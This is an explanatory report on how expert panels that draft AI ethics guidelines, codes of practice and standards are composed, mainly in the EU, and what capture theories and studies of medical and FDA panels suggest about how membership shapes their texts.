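# Who writes AI safety norms, and how the make-up of expert panels shapes them

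## The bodies that write AI norms and how their members are chosen

AI norms are written statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, including lists of ethical principles, codes of practice for companies, and technical standards. Governments and companies often appoint an expert panel to draft the text or advise on it, and arguments about the text easily turn into arguments about who sat on the panel. This happened with the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. Two members of the expert group behind them were assigned to name "red lines", uses of AI that would be off limits whatever their benefits. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports from interviews with members that industry representatives objected. The final text does not contain the phrase "red lines".

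### Five kinds of body

The EU group was a government advisory panel. The convener of such a panel, here the European Commission (the EU's executive), picks the members, sets their task and receives a text that it may use or ignore. The Commission selected 52 experts through a month-long call for applications, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reproduces the official register entry. UNESCO, Singapore and the United Kingdom have had committees with similar mandates, as Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) note in *Trustworthy AI in practice*.

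The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers, the companies that develop AI models and put them on the market. For general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, such as large language models, the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. In its *Call for expression of interest* (2024), the European AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, reserved the drafting for a few chairs and vice-chairs, whom it would pick from independent experts. Companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society (non-profit groups such as consumer bodies and unions) could join a plenary and comment.

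Standards committees write technical specifications, and national standards bodies send most of the specialists on them. Scientific panels supply evidence and warnings. The AI Act's panel has 60 members, and the United Nations has its own. Companies have also set up ethics boards. Google announced an advisory council in 2019 and cancelled it a week later after a public outcry, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

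| Body and example | Who appoints | Who pays | Who drafts | How a text passes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government advisory panel (EU expert group of 2018) | The convener, here after an open call | Mostly members' own employers, for their time | Members, often in small working groups | Members settle on a common text and hand it to the convener | None, though lawmakers may borrow from it |
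| Drafting group for a code (EU general-purpose AI code) | The AI Office picks the chairs; eligible applicants join the plenary | Nobody pays chairs or participants; a contractor handles logistics | Chairs and vice-chairs | The AI Office and a board of member states assess it; the Commission may approve it | Voluntary, but providers can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| Standards committee (JTC 21, the European committee for AI) | National standards bodies | Mostly the experts' employers | Working groups of experts | Consensus, then a vote of national bodies | Voluntary, but some standards create a presumption of compliance |
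| International scientific panel (AI Act Scientific Panel) | The Commission | The Commission, for tasks it requests | Panel members | The panel adopts its own advice and alerts | Advisory |
| Company ethics board (Google's council of 2019) | The company | The company | Members or company staff | The company decides what to adopt | None outside the company |

The members of a body may not be the people who write its norms. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office required the code's chairs to have no financial interest that could affect their independence, so there should be no industry seats among the drafters, though there would be many in the plenary. Counting seats in either group would miss the separate workshops with the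 chairs, to which the AI Office invited model providers in every drafting round because it considered them the code's main addressees.

### From principle to law

None of these bodies can pass a law, and a company that ignored the 2019 guidelines faced no penalty. Such texts gain force in stages, as people with legal powers adopt them.

The expert group's guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including safety, transparency and non-discrimination. The European Commission said these requirements would guide its coming legislation and drew on the group's work for its 2020 White Paper on AI. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it used only five of the seven, according to EUobserver, and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were too vague for a legal act. Lawmakers can also restore what a panel removed, though this may take years. Those who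 drafted the red lines had wanted to rule out the scoring of citizens, and the Act now bans unfair scoring that threatens people's rights.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, but that duty does not specify which tests to run. The code supplies such details. Providers can show that they meet the Act by following the code, by using other adequate means, or by following a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request) once a suitable one exists. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafters had failed to deliver an adequate code, but it judged the code adequate, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert.

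The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects a provider either to have signed the voluntary code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the office assesses even companies that refused to sign against those chapters, so the choice of the 13 drafters affects them too.

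### Personal capacity and representation

People sit on panels on different terms, and the terms determine what anyone checks about them. The rulebook for the Commission's advisory groups, the European Commission's *establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), has five types of member:

- Type A: individuals in a personal capacity, who must act independently and in the public interest.
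- Type B: individuals who represent an interest that several organisations share.
- Type C: organisations, which nominate their own representatives.
- Type D: authorities of EU member states.
- Type E: other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations.

Only Type A applicants have to file a declaration of interests. Officials, usually from the unit that manages the group, then check for a conflict of interest, which the rules define broadly as an interest that may compromise a person's independence or that others could reasonably perceive as doing so. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, exclude the person from certain discussions, drafting work or votes, or appoint the person as a Type B member after consulting the stakeholders concerned. This last option makes some sense, since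 nobody expects a representative to be impartial. But it lets a few officials decide whether an expert with the same ties is classed as independent, classed as a representative of interests, or left out of the group.

In reply to a parliamentary question, Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had carried out such checks on members of the 2018 group who served in a personal capacity (Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission, 2022). EUobserver reported that the Commission had refused a request for the declarations because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not repeat the checks.

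The terms for the AI Act's Scientific Panel are stricter. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) required members to serve in a personal capacity, not delegate their work, and declare their own relevant interests and those of close family members. It also promised to publish the declarations. Under the Commission regulation that established the panel, members should also be independent of any AI provider and be paid for the tasks they carry out. The panel must include one to three experts from each EU or associated country, and at least 80% of the panel must come from those countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

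Companies and campaigners have a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Its 174 non-permanent members were chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). In 2018 the Commission put independent experts and interest representatives in one group and asked them for a single text. It now keeps them apart, which makes it easier to see whether a person is speaking as an independent expert or on behalf of an interest.

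A person's employer is a poor guide to their role on such a body. The Council of Europe's *Nominations received for the working group* (2021) lists the people whom governments put forward to work on a legal framework for AI. Belgium nominated a law professor from KU Leuven, while Bosnia and Herzegovina nominated a diplomat from its foreign ministry. Sorting the list by employer would put the professor under academia, even though a government nominated her.

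### Why counts of industry members differ

Journalists and officials have published several counts of the 2018 expert group, and the industry share depends on whom they include.

| Count | Industry members | All members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta, companies only | 23 | 52 | 44% |
| Klöver and Fanta, with lobby associations | 26 | 52 | 50% |
| Breton, final membership | 23 | 50 | 46% |
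| EUobserver, business interests | 26 | 56 | 46% |
| EUobserver, adding members at institutions with Big Tech funding | at least 35 | 56 | at least 62% |

The last row is the sum of two figures that EUobserver reported separately. Part of the variation comes from turnover. When members left, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, so the total of 56 probably includes people who never served at the same time.

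Trade associations account for the gap between the first two rows. DigitalEurope, which had a seat in the group, is a lobby association rather than a company, but its members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. A tally by employer would count the German software company SAP once, for its employee in the group, although SAP also belonged to DigitalEurope and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member of the group, objected to the industry's weight in it.

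It is harder to tell whose interests consultants and lawyers represent, because membership lists do not name their clients. The Commission's Type C category covers law firms and consultancies along with companies, universities and charities. Asking people to declare their ties is of limited help. The Dutch research group SOMO examined the participants at Commission workshops on the Digital Markets Act, a law about the largest online platforms. The organisers had asked everyone to disclose any affiliation with those platforms, but most of those with known ties through contracts, funding or business associations did not answer. Outsiders studying standards committees first have to work out who the members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on interviews with more than ten people, social media and public documents for *Bias baked in* (2025).

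Academics with company funding are the most contested members. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members worked at institutions with financial ties to Big Tech. Luciano Floridi headed a laboratory at Oxford that Google and Microsoft funded, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that the money had affected their work for the group. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. If so, a panel can be lopsided even when its members are sincere.

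That is a fair reason to report funding ties, but a weak one for counting each tie as an industry seat. The digital rights group Access Now also receives money from technology companies, yet inside the expert group it pushed for regulation and red lines. A broad enough definition of industry would include Access Now, even though it argued against the industry side. It is more useful to report company employees, industry associations and industry-funded academics separately, so that readers can combine the counts to suit their question.

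The Advisory Forum raises the same difficulty. The AI Act requires it to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* explains. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* reports that 36 of the 174 members, about 21%, come from organisations registered as non-profit. This figure alone does not show whether the Forum is balanced, because a business association can be a non-profit and a public university may be registered as something else. In November 2026 the members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

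### Unequal seats and influence

By any of these counts, industry had far more seats in the 2018 group than consumer and civil rights organisations, which had ten by Klöver and Fanta's count and fewer by the others. Breton defended the mix, arguing that the group also had to advise on investment and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors. People can disagree about whether the mix was fair without knowing how it affected the guidelines.

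The number of seats companies hold on a panel is weak evidence of their influence on its text. Members do not always take the position their employer would suggest. For example, Urs Bergmann, one of the two people who drew up the red lines, worked for the online retailer Zalando. Companies can also press their case from outside a panel, through consultations or directly with the convener, and might have got the same wording with half the seats. A convener that wants a mild text can also ask for one, regardless of who sits on the panel.

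Showing that a panel's make-up influenced its text would require comparing the text with what a different panel would have written under the same mandate and deadline. In the EU case, EUobserver reported from internal documents that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. That panel was never formed, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as earlier drafts of the same text or texts on the same subject by differently composed panels. For each substitute, they have to determine whether the wording differs because of who the members were or because of something else that also differed.

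## Why membership might change the text: theories and a worked example

Suppose a panel with many industry members writes a mild text. The industry members may have bargained for it on behalf of their employers or persuaded the other members. They may also have known that a stricter rule would not work. Scholars have developed each of these explanations, mostly for regulators rather than expert panels, and they disagree about how changing the members would affect the text. The oldest account of industry influence suggests that it might have very little effect.

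### Capture as an exchange

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his account, an industry offers a political party votes, money and the services of its people. In return, the state uses its coercive power to help the industry, through subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to make it worth studying the policy and organising against it.

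Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railways less because rail hauls were longer. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, gave much weaker results.

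Economists of the time criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners or to those who appointed them, because only different political support would produce a different commission. By the same reasoning, a panel convener that depends on an industry's goodwill could replace the industry members with academics and still get a mild text, because it would choose agreeable academics.

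Later writers called this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. His reasoning also applies to groups other than the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, schools and healthcare among the interests that AI may threaten and that could try to sway a regulator. People from these fields may sit on a panel as independent experts or civil society representatives, and they too have interests to protect.

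### Capture through a shared outlook

In Stigler's theory, politicians respond to votes and money. The legal scholar James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the financial crisis that began in 2007, even when they may have believed they were serving the public. He proposed that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He called this cultural capture. In one of his anecdotes, a bank executive at a meeting introduced himself to someone he took for an official from the new consumer protection bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator.

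Most of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments on people who were not regulators. In one, the Swiss army had assigned trainee officers to platoons at random, and the trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and the stars got better offers in a bargaining game. These games are very different from writing a banking rule. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because regulators also have plausible reasons for their beliefs.

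Such effects seem likely on a panel that meets for months and whose members rely on whoever seems to know the technology best. Industry members could then influence the text without winning a vote, by changing what the others consider reasonable. But a panel without industry members can also adopt the industry's outlook, for example if it includes academics who trained alongside the companies' researchers.

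Capture in the strict sense is even harder to establish. Kwak's definition, which comes from the book in which his chapter appeared, requires that regulation has repeatedly moved away from the public interest and that the industry deliberately caused this. A text may meet neither condition even if companies like it.

### Expertise, independent and industrial

Experts can also gain influence because officials do not know what to do. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

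Haas argued that governments facing a threat such as damage to the ozone layer may not know what their own interests require, so they ask specialists to explain the causes and the likely results of each option. The explanation shapes what the governments want. If the specialists later take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last. Haas also accepted that power limits this influence. One study of economic planning after the Second World War, in the journal issue he was introducing, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from day-to-day politics.

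If Haas is right, a member's school of thought matters more than their employer. A panel of university researchers who study discrimination by existing systems could write a different text from a panel of university researchers who worry about losing control of future ones. By Haas's definition, the two groups may not belong to the same epistemic community, since they disagree about which problem is central. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most later research looked only at groups of scientists. Haas's definition could also include engineers at AI companies.

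The argument for giving those engineers seats is that developers know things outsiders cannot see, such as how they trained a model, which tests they ran and what a safeguard would cost. A panel without those engineers might demand a test that nobody can run, or one that every model passes. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, makes a similar point about finance, where regulators have to depend on firms because the firms have more information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) starts from the same imbalance but warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own.

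Public comments on AI policy offer one test of whether companies supply the evidence. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources cited. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

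This finding doesn't fit either side's view well. Companies do not seem to be overwhelming American regulators with technical evidence, at least through public comments, but they are not the main source of it either. However, citations are a poor measure of inside knowledge, because an engineer who reports that a safeguard makes a model unusably slow may have nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues also studied comments that anyone could submit, and companies may say more in closed meetings.

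A panel seat may be valuable for the connections it brings, which have little to do with the member's knowledge. Logeart (2025) compared similar organisations that lobbied the EU and found that those with access to policymakers were more likely to succeed. Using the turnover of officials between terms, Logeart attributed the effect mainly to political connections and less to the information that organisations passed on. The study concerns lobbying, but panel members also get to know the officials who run the panel.

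### How AI companies influence policy

The most direct attempt to find out which of these routes AI companies use is an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly about American policy. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

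| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, computing power and posts |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives |
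| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage, for example with sponsored content |

Companies can use all six channels without a seat on any panel. But Wei and colleagues, citing one interviewee, mention that having too many industry members on an advisory council or standards body could help companies capture it. One former staffer said that at a congressional hearing, former senior officials whom a cryptocurrency exchange had hired mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

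The interviews only partly fit the older theories. Stigler argued that industries want regulation that keeps rivals out, but only three interviewees discussed AI companies using policy to affect competition. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Nobody suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in banking, although several mentioned the status of AI executives. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

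These numbers are the opinions of a small, non-random group of experts after they saw a list, and do not measure how much any channel changed a policy. The study also deliberately left out ways industry influence might do good. Spending on AI lobbying in the United States has grown since then, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026).

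In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including direct involvement in rulemaking and the setting of standards in industry consortia, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying featured in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection compiled by researchers, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News reports would also probably miss a change of wording made quietly in a committee.

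### A worked example

None of this work isolates the effect of a seat, but a simple model can show when a seat should matter. Suppose the strictness of a text runs from 0 (no constraint) to 10. Each panel member has a preferred strictness and likes a text less the further it is from that point. Of the panel's 52 members, 51 prefer 7 and one prefers 2.

If the panel decides by majority vote and anyone can propose an amendment, the text ends up at 7 with or without the lone member, because 7 beats every alternative by 51 votes to one.

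Now suppose the panel works by consensus, so a text passes only if no member sustains an objection. Each member compares the draft with the fallback, which is what happens if the panel agrees on nothing. A member who prefers *p* accepts a text *x* when |*x* − *p*| ≤ |*f* − *p*|, where *f* is the fallback. If the fallback is no guideline, *f* is 0. The lone member prefers 2, which is two points above the fallback, so this member accepts texts up to two points higher and blocks anything above 4. The other 51 would take almost any guideline over none, so they have to settle for 4 at most.

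Suppose instead that the legislature will pass a law at 8 if the panel fails. The lone member dislikes that law so much that they would accept any text up to 8. The other members are only one point away from the law, so they accept only texts from 6 to 8, and any agreement must lie in that range. The lone member, who could previously hold the text down to 4, now has to accept at least 6, even though the membership hasn't changed.

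| Fallback | Member at 2 accepts | Members at 7 accept | All accept | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guideline) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 (moderate law) | 0 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 only | 5 |
| 8 (strict law) | 0 to 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 7 |
| 10 (very strict law) | 0 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 7 |

The last column is narrower because it leaves out texts that every member likes less than some other acceptable text. With a fallback of 0, for example, everyone prefers 2 to 1. A moderate law at 5 leaves nothing to negotiate, since any move away from it hurts one side. The bottom row shows that a harsher threat can lead to a milder text, because members at 7 would rather accept 4 than see a law at 10.

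Within the likely range, the result depends on the drafter. If the fallback is 0 and the others can only accept or reject the draft, a drafter who prefers 7 will write 4, while one who prefers 2 will write 2. The 51 would accept 2 because it is closer than 0 to the 7 they prefer. They would also accept it in a majority vote if the rules barred amendments. Voting protects a majority from an unsympathetic drafter only if its members can change the draft.

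Membership does decide the outcome when a panel votes and opinion is closely divided. Suppose 27 members prefer 7 and 25 prefer 3. With amendments allowed, the majority chooses 7. If the convener replaces two of the 27 with people who prefer 3, there is a 27 to 25 majority for 3, and the text falls from 7 to 3. In the first panel, where 51 members preferred 7, the convener could have replaced 24 of them without changing the result of a vote.

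If the panel decides by consensus and issues no guideline when it fails to agree, the same two replacements make no difference. Members at 3 accept anything up to 6 both before and after the replacements, and the text ends up somewhere between 3 and 6.

### What to look for in real panels

Under the model, seat shares should matter most where members vote, especially where a few seats would change the majority. Where members need consensus, as in much standards work, single objectors, drafters and the fallback if members can't agree should matter most. A company that can refuse to sign a voluntary code has something like an objector's power even without a seat.

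In the first example, removing the one member at 2 would raise the text from at most 4 to 7, whereas adding 20 members at 2 would leave the limit at 4. A researcher who plotted industry's share of seats against strictness across many consensus panels might therefore find hardly any relationship, even though membership had greatly changed some of the texts. To detect the effect, the researcher would need to know who objected, who wrote the draft and what the members expected to happen if they failed to agree.

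Preferences are fixed in the model, which both Haas and Kwak would dispute. If industry members persuade two of the 27 to prefer 3, the text changes just as it did when the convener replaced them, but the membership list stays the same. Everyone in the model also knows how strict a text is. In practice, a member with technical knowledge may see that an impressive requirement is easy to satisfy, so that a text the others take for a 7 works like a 3. The same knowledge could also help the panel avoid a burdensome rule that achieves nothing.

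The model leaves out the effort of objecting. A member whose employer pays for the time can keep an objection going through one more meeting, while an unpaid member may give up and accept the draft. Members can also use delay as a tactic, although only one interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues raised the possibility that companies were deliberately slowing standards bodies down. Real texts also cover many subjects, so members can trade a concession on one clause for a gain on another.

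The convener is also missing. It often sets the decision rule, and it can sometimes change the fallback by threatening to legislate. If, as Stigler's argument suggests, the convener appoints people who already want the text it wants, membership and text will match even if the members had little influence.

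## What studies of expert panels outside AI have found

The members' influence is easier to separate from the convener's when a researcher chooses the members. Medical researchers in England chose the members of panels like those that write clinical guidelines, which doctors consult when deciding on a treatment.

### Guideline panels with different members

In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) analysed ratings from 346 clinicians on 20 panels. Half the panels had only general practitioners (GPs), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. The panels considered four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain: cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, a short form of psychodynamic therapy, and antidepressants. In each of 64 scenarios,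 members rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that a treatment was a good option.

Sixteen of the panels had about 11 members each and met in person. Members first sent in their ratings by post. At the meeting they saw how the whole panel had rated each scenario, discussed the differences and rated again in private. The other four panels were larger and worked entirely by post. A panel's verdict was its median rating, so no single member could block it.

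Profession made the largest difference. For chronic fatigue, GPs at first rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5. They rated behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower and the other two treatments about 0.3 points higher. The 1.2-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of average ratings among clinicians of the same profession, age and sex, which was about 0.8 points.

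Discussion narrowed the disagreement only a little. Members moved toward the panel's median by about 0.3 points for every point that their first rating differed from it. But mental health professionals also shifted slightly more in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did. On these estimates, the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from 1.2 points to about 1.

GPs on the mixed panels rated the treatments much as GPs on the single-profession panels did, so the specialists do not seem to have persuaded them. This gives little support to Kwak's idea that people adopt the outlook of higher-status colleagues, although one meeting allows less time for that than months on a panel would. Averaged over all scenarios, the two kinds of panel did not differ significantly in their median ratings. Opposite shifts may have cancelled out in that average, since the specialists liked some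 treatments more than GPs did and others less.

The panels that met in person agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. The GP-only panels agreed with it more often than those that combined GPs and specialists. Agreement was also more likely when the organisers supplied a literature review or when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed.

The researchers invited clinicians to these panels at random, and only 6.8% of those invited to a meeting took part. Conveners of real guideline panels usually look for recognised experts, who may hold firmer views and change them even less.

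*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not. People subject to a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. This is probably the closest medical parallel to an AI company's employee helping to write rules for AI companies. The review found no clear pattern by country and, apart from specialty, little general evidence that members' characteristics mattered. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites the review as consistent evidence that composition influences recommendations, which is accurate for specialty but too broad for other characteristics.

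Even if a panel's membership is proven to affect its conclusions, that doesn't settle which panel is preferable. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, written to advise the World Health Organization, points out that the arguments for mixed panels, such as that members' biases may balance one another, rest largely on logic.

Besides financial ties, panel members' earlier work on a subject can bias them. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* counted commitments such as papers, editorials and previous guidelines. On the panels it covered, 71% of the clinical experts had at least one such conflict, compared with 14% of methodologists, who specialise in how to weigh evidence. A convener could reduce these conflicts by appointing more methodologists, but would lose people who know how the treatments work in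 practice.

### Company ties and votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The members vote one by one, and the transcripts record their votes and the ties they declared. The agency makes the final decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021, and that when the two disagreed, the agency was more often the one in favour of approval.

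*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73% of them. The committees excluded members from meetings in only about 1% of cases. The researchers compared the declared conflicts with the votes at 76 meetings that had a usable yes-or-no vote on a product.

Committees with a larger share of conflicted members were no more likely to back the drug. When the researchers excluded the votes of everyone with a conflict, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, and stayed the same at four. No result switched between approval and rejection.

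At a 2005 meeting outside their sample, however, conflicted members' votes changed the outcome for two of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed, 34 were unanimous, so excluding conflicted members could not have reversed them.

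*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from those who also had ties to its competitors.

| Study | Member's tie | Effect on voting for the sponsor's drug | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
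| Lurie and colleagues | Competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| Lurie and colleagues | Either | Relative risk 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 | about 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | about 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Pham-Kanter | Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | Odds ratio 4.97 | about 1.6 to 15 |

The last three intervals are approximations based on the reported p-values. A relative risk of 1.10 means that members with a tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Odds ratios look larger than the differences they describe. If 60% of members without ties voted yes, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that 69% of members tied only to the sponsor did. The odds ratio for members on the sponsor's advisory boards would mean that 88% of them voted yes.

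Incentives could explain why exclusive ties matter more. Approval helps the company that makes a drug and usually hurts companies that sell rival treatments. A consultant paid only by the maker has a reason to vote yes, while one also paid by its rivals has reasons to vote either way. An expert in demand at several companies also has less to lose by annoying one of them.

Pham-Kanter's estimate is statistically significant for exclusive ties but not for mixed ties. This is weak evidence of a difference between them, because the intervals overlap so much that the two effects could be the same size. The advisory board result is stronger, though its interval runs from a moderate effect to a very large one.

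Lurie and colleagues also found that members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the sponsor's drug, although such a vote would usually go against the competitor's interest. At the 18 meetings analysed, these members cast 36 favourable votes, compared with about 30 expected if they had voted like their colleagues. The researchers suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. They also note that the FDA may have screened out the most serious sponsor ties, and that only 11 meetings were available for measuring the effect of those that remained.

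If attitude is the explanation, the payments may not have changed anyone's vote. Companies may hire people who already think well of new drugs. An agency could then ban the ties and still appoint people with the same attitude.

The evidence on clinical guidelines is similarly uncertain. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports a 2020 systematic review by Nejstgaard and co-authors, which estimated that favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest (95% interval 0.93 to 1.69). That range includes a small reduction, no effect and a substantial increase.

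Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' ties affect votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. In the period Lurie and colleagues studied, drug sponsors had paid for speakers' travel in 47 instances. Public speakers had no seat or vote on the committees, so membership rules would not have applied to them. Whether their testimony changed any votes is a separate question.

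### Tests of disclosure, exclusion and balance rules

In January 2002 the FDA began asking committee members to disclose more about their conflicts at meetings on specific products, including the type of tie and its approximate value. Compliance was high, but Lurie and colleagues found that the guidance had little impact on how many members had conflicts or how many sat out a meeting. The guidance did not require members to name the competitor they had ties to, and the share of conflicts in which the company was named fell from 54% to 1%. The study compared disclosures and exclusions before and after the guidance, but not whether fuller disclosure changed any votes. The UN's scientific panel on AI also relies on members' declarations of interest.

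Excluding people had clearer effects, some of them unexpected. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied FDA committees before and after an act of Congress that effectively kept out members with conflicts of interest. They found that the average expertise of the members dropped sharply after the act and that votes for approval increased.

Their other results help explain this. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than financial ties did. Ties were associated with slightly more votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but with fewer under a broader definition. Members with more expertise were also more likely to hold waivers, which are official permissions to take part despite a conflict. Removing people with ties therefore removed expertise too, and less expert members may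 find it harder to spot weaknesses in a company's data. But the comparison between the two periods also depends on the committees having reviewed similar drugs in both, and the drugs may have improved.

*Conflicted scientists* (McComas, 2005) describes a "shared pool" dilemma, in which the FDA and the companies it regulates want the same specialists. Many of the 92 FDA advisers McComas studied seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. Their view deserves some weight because they had seen the committees at work, but a strict rule against conflicts might have excluded them.

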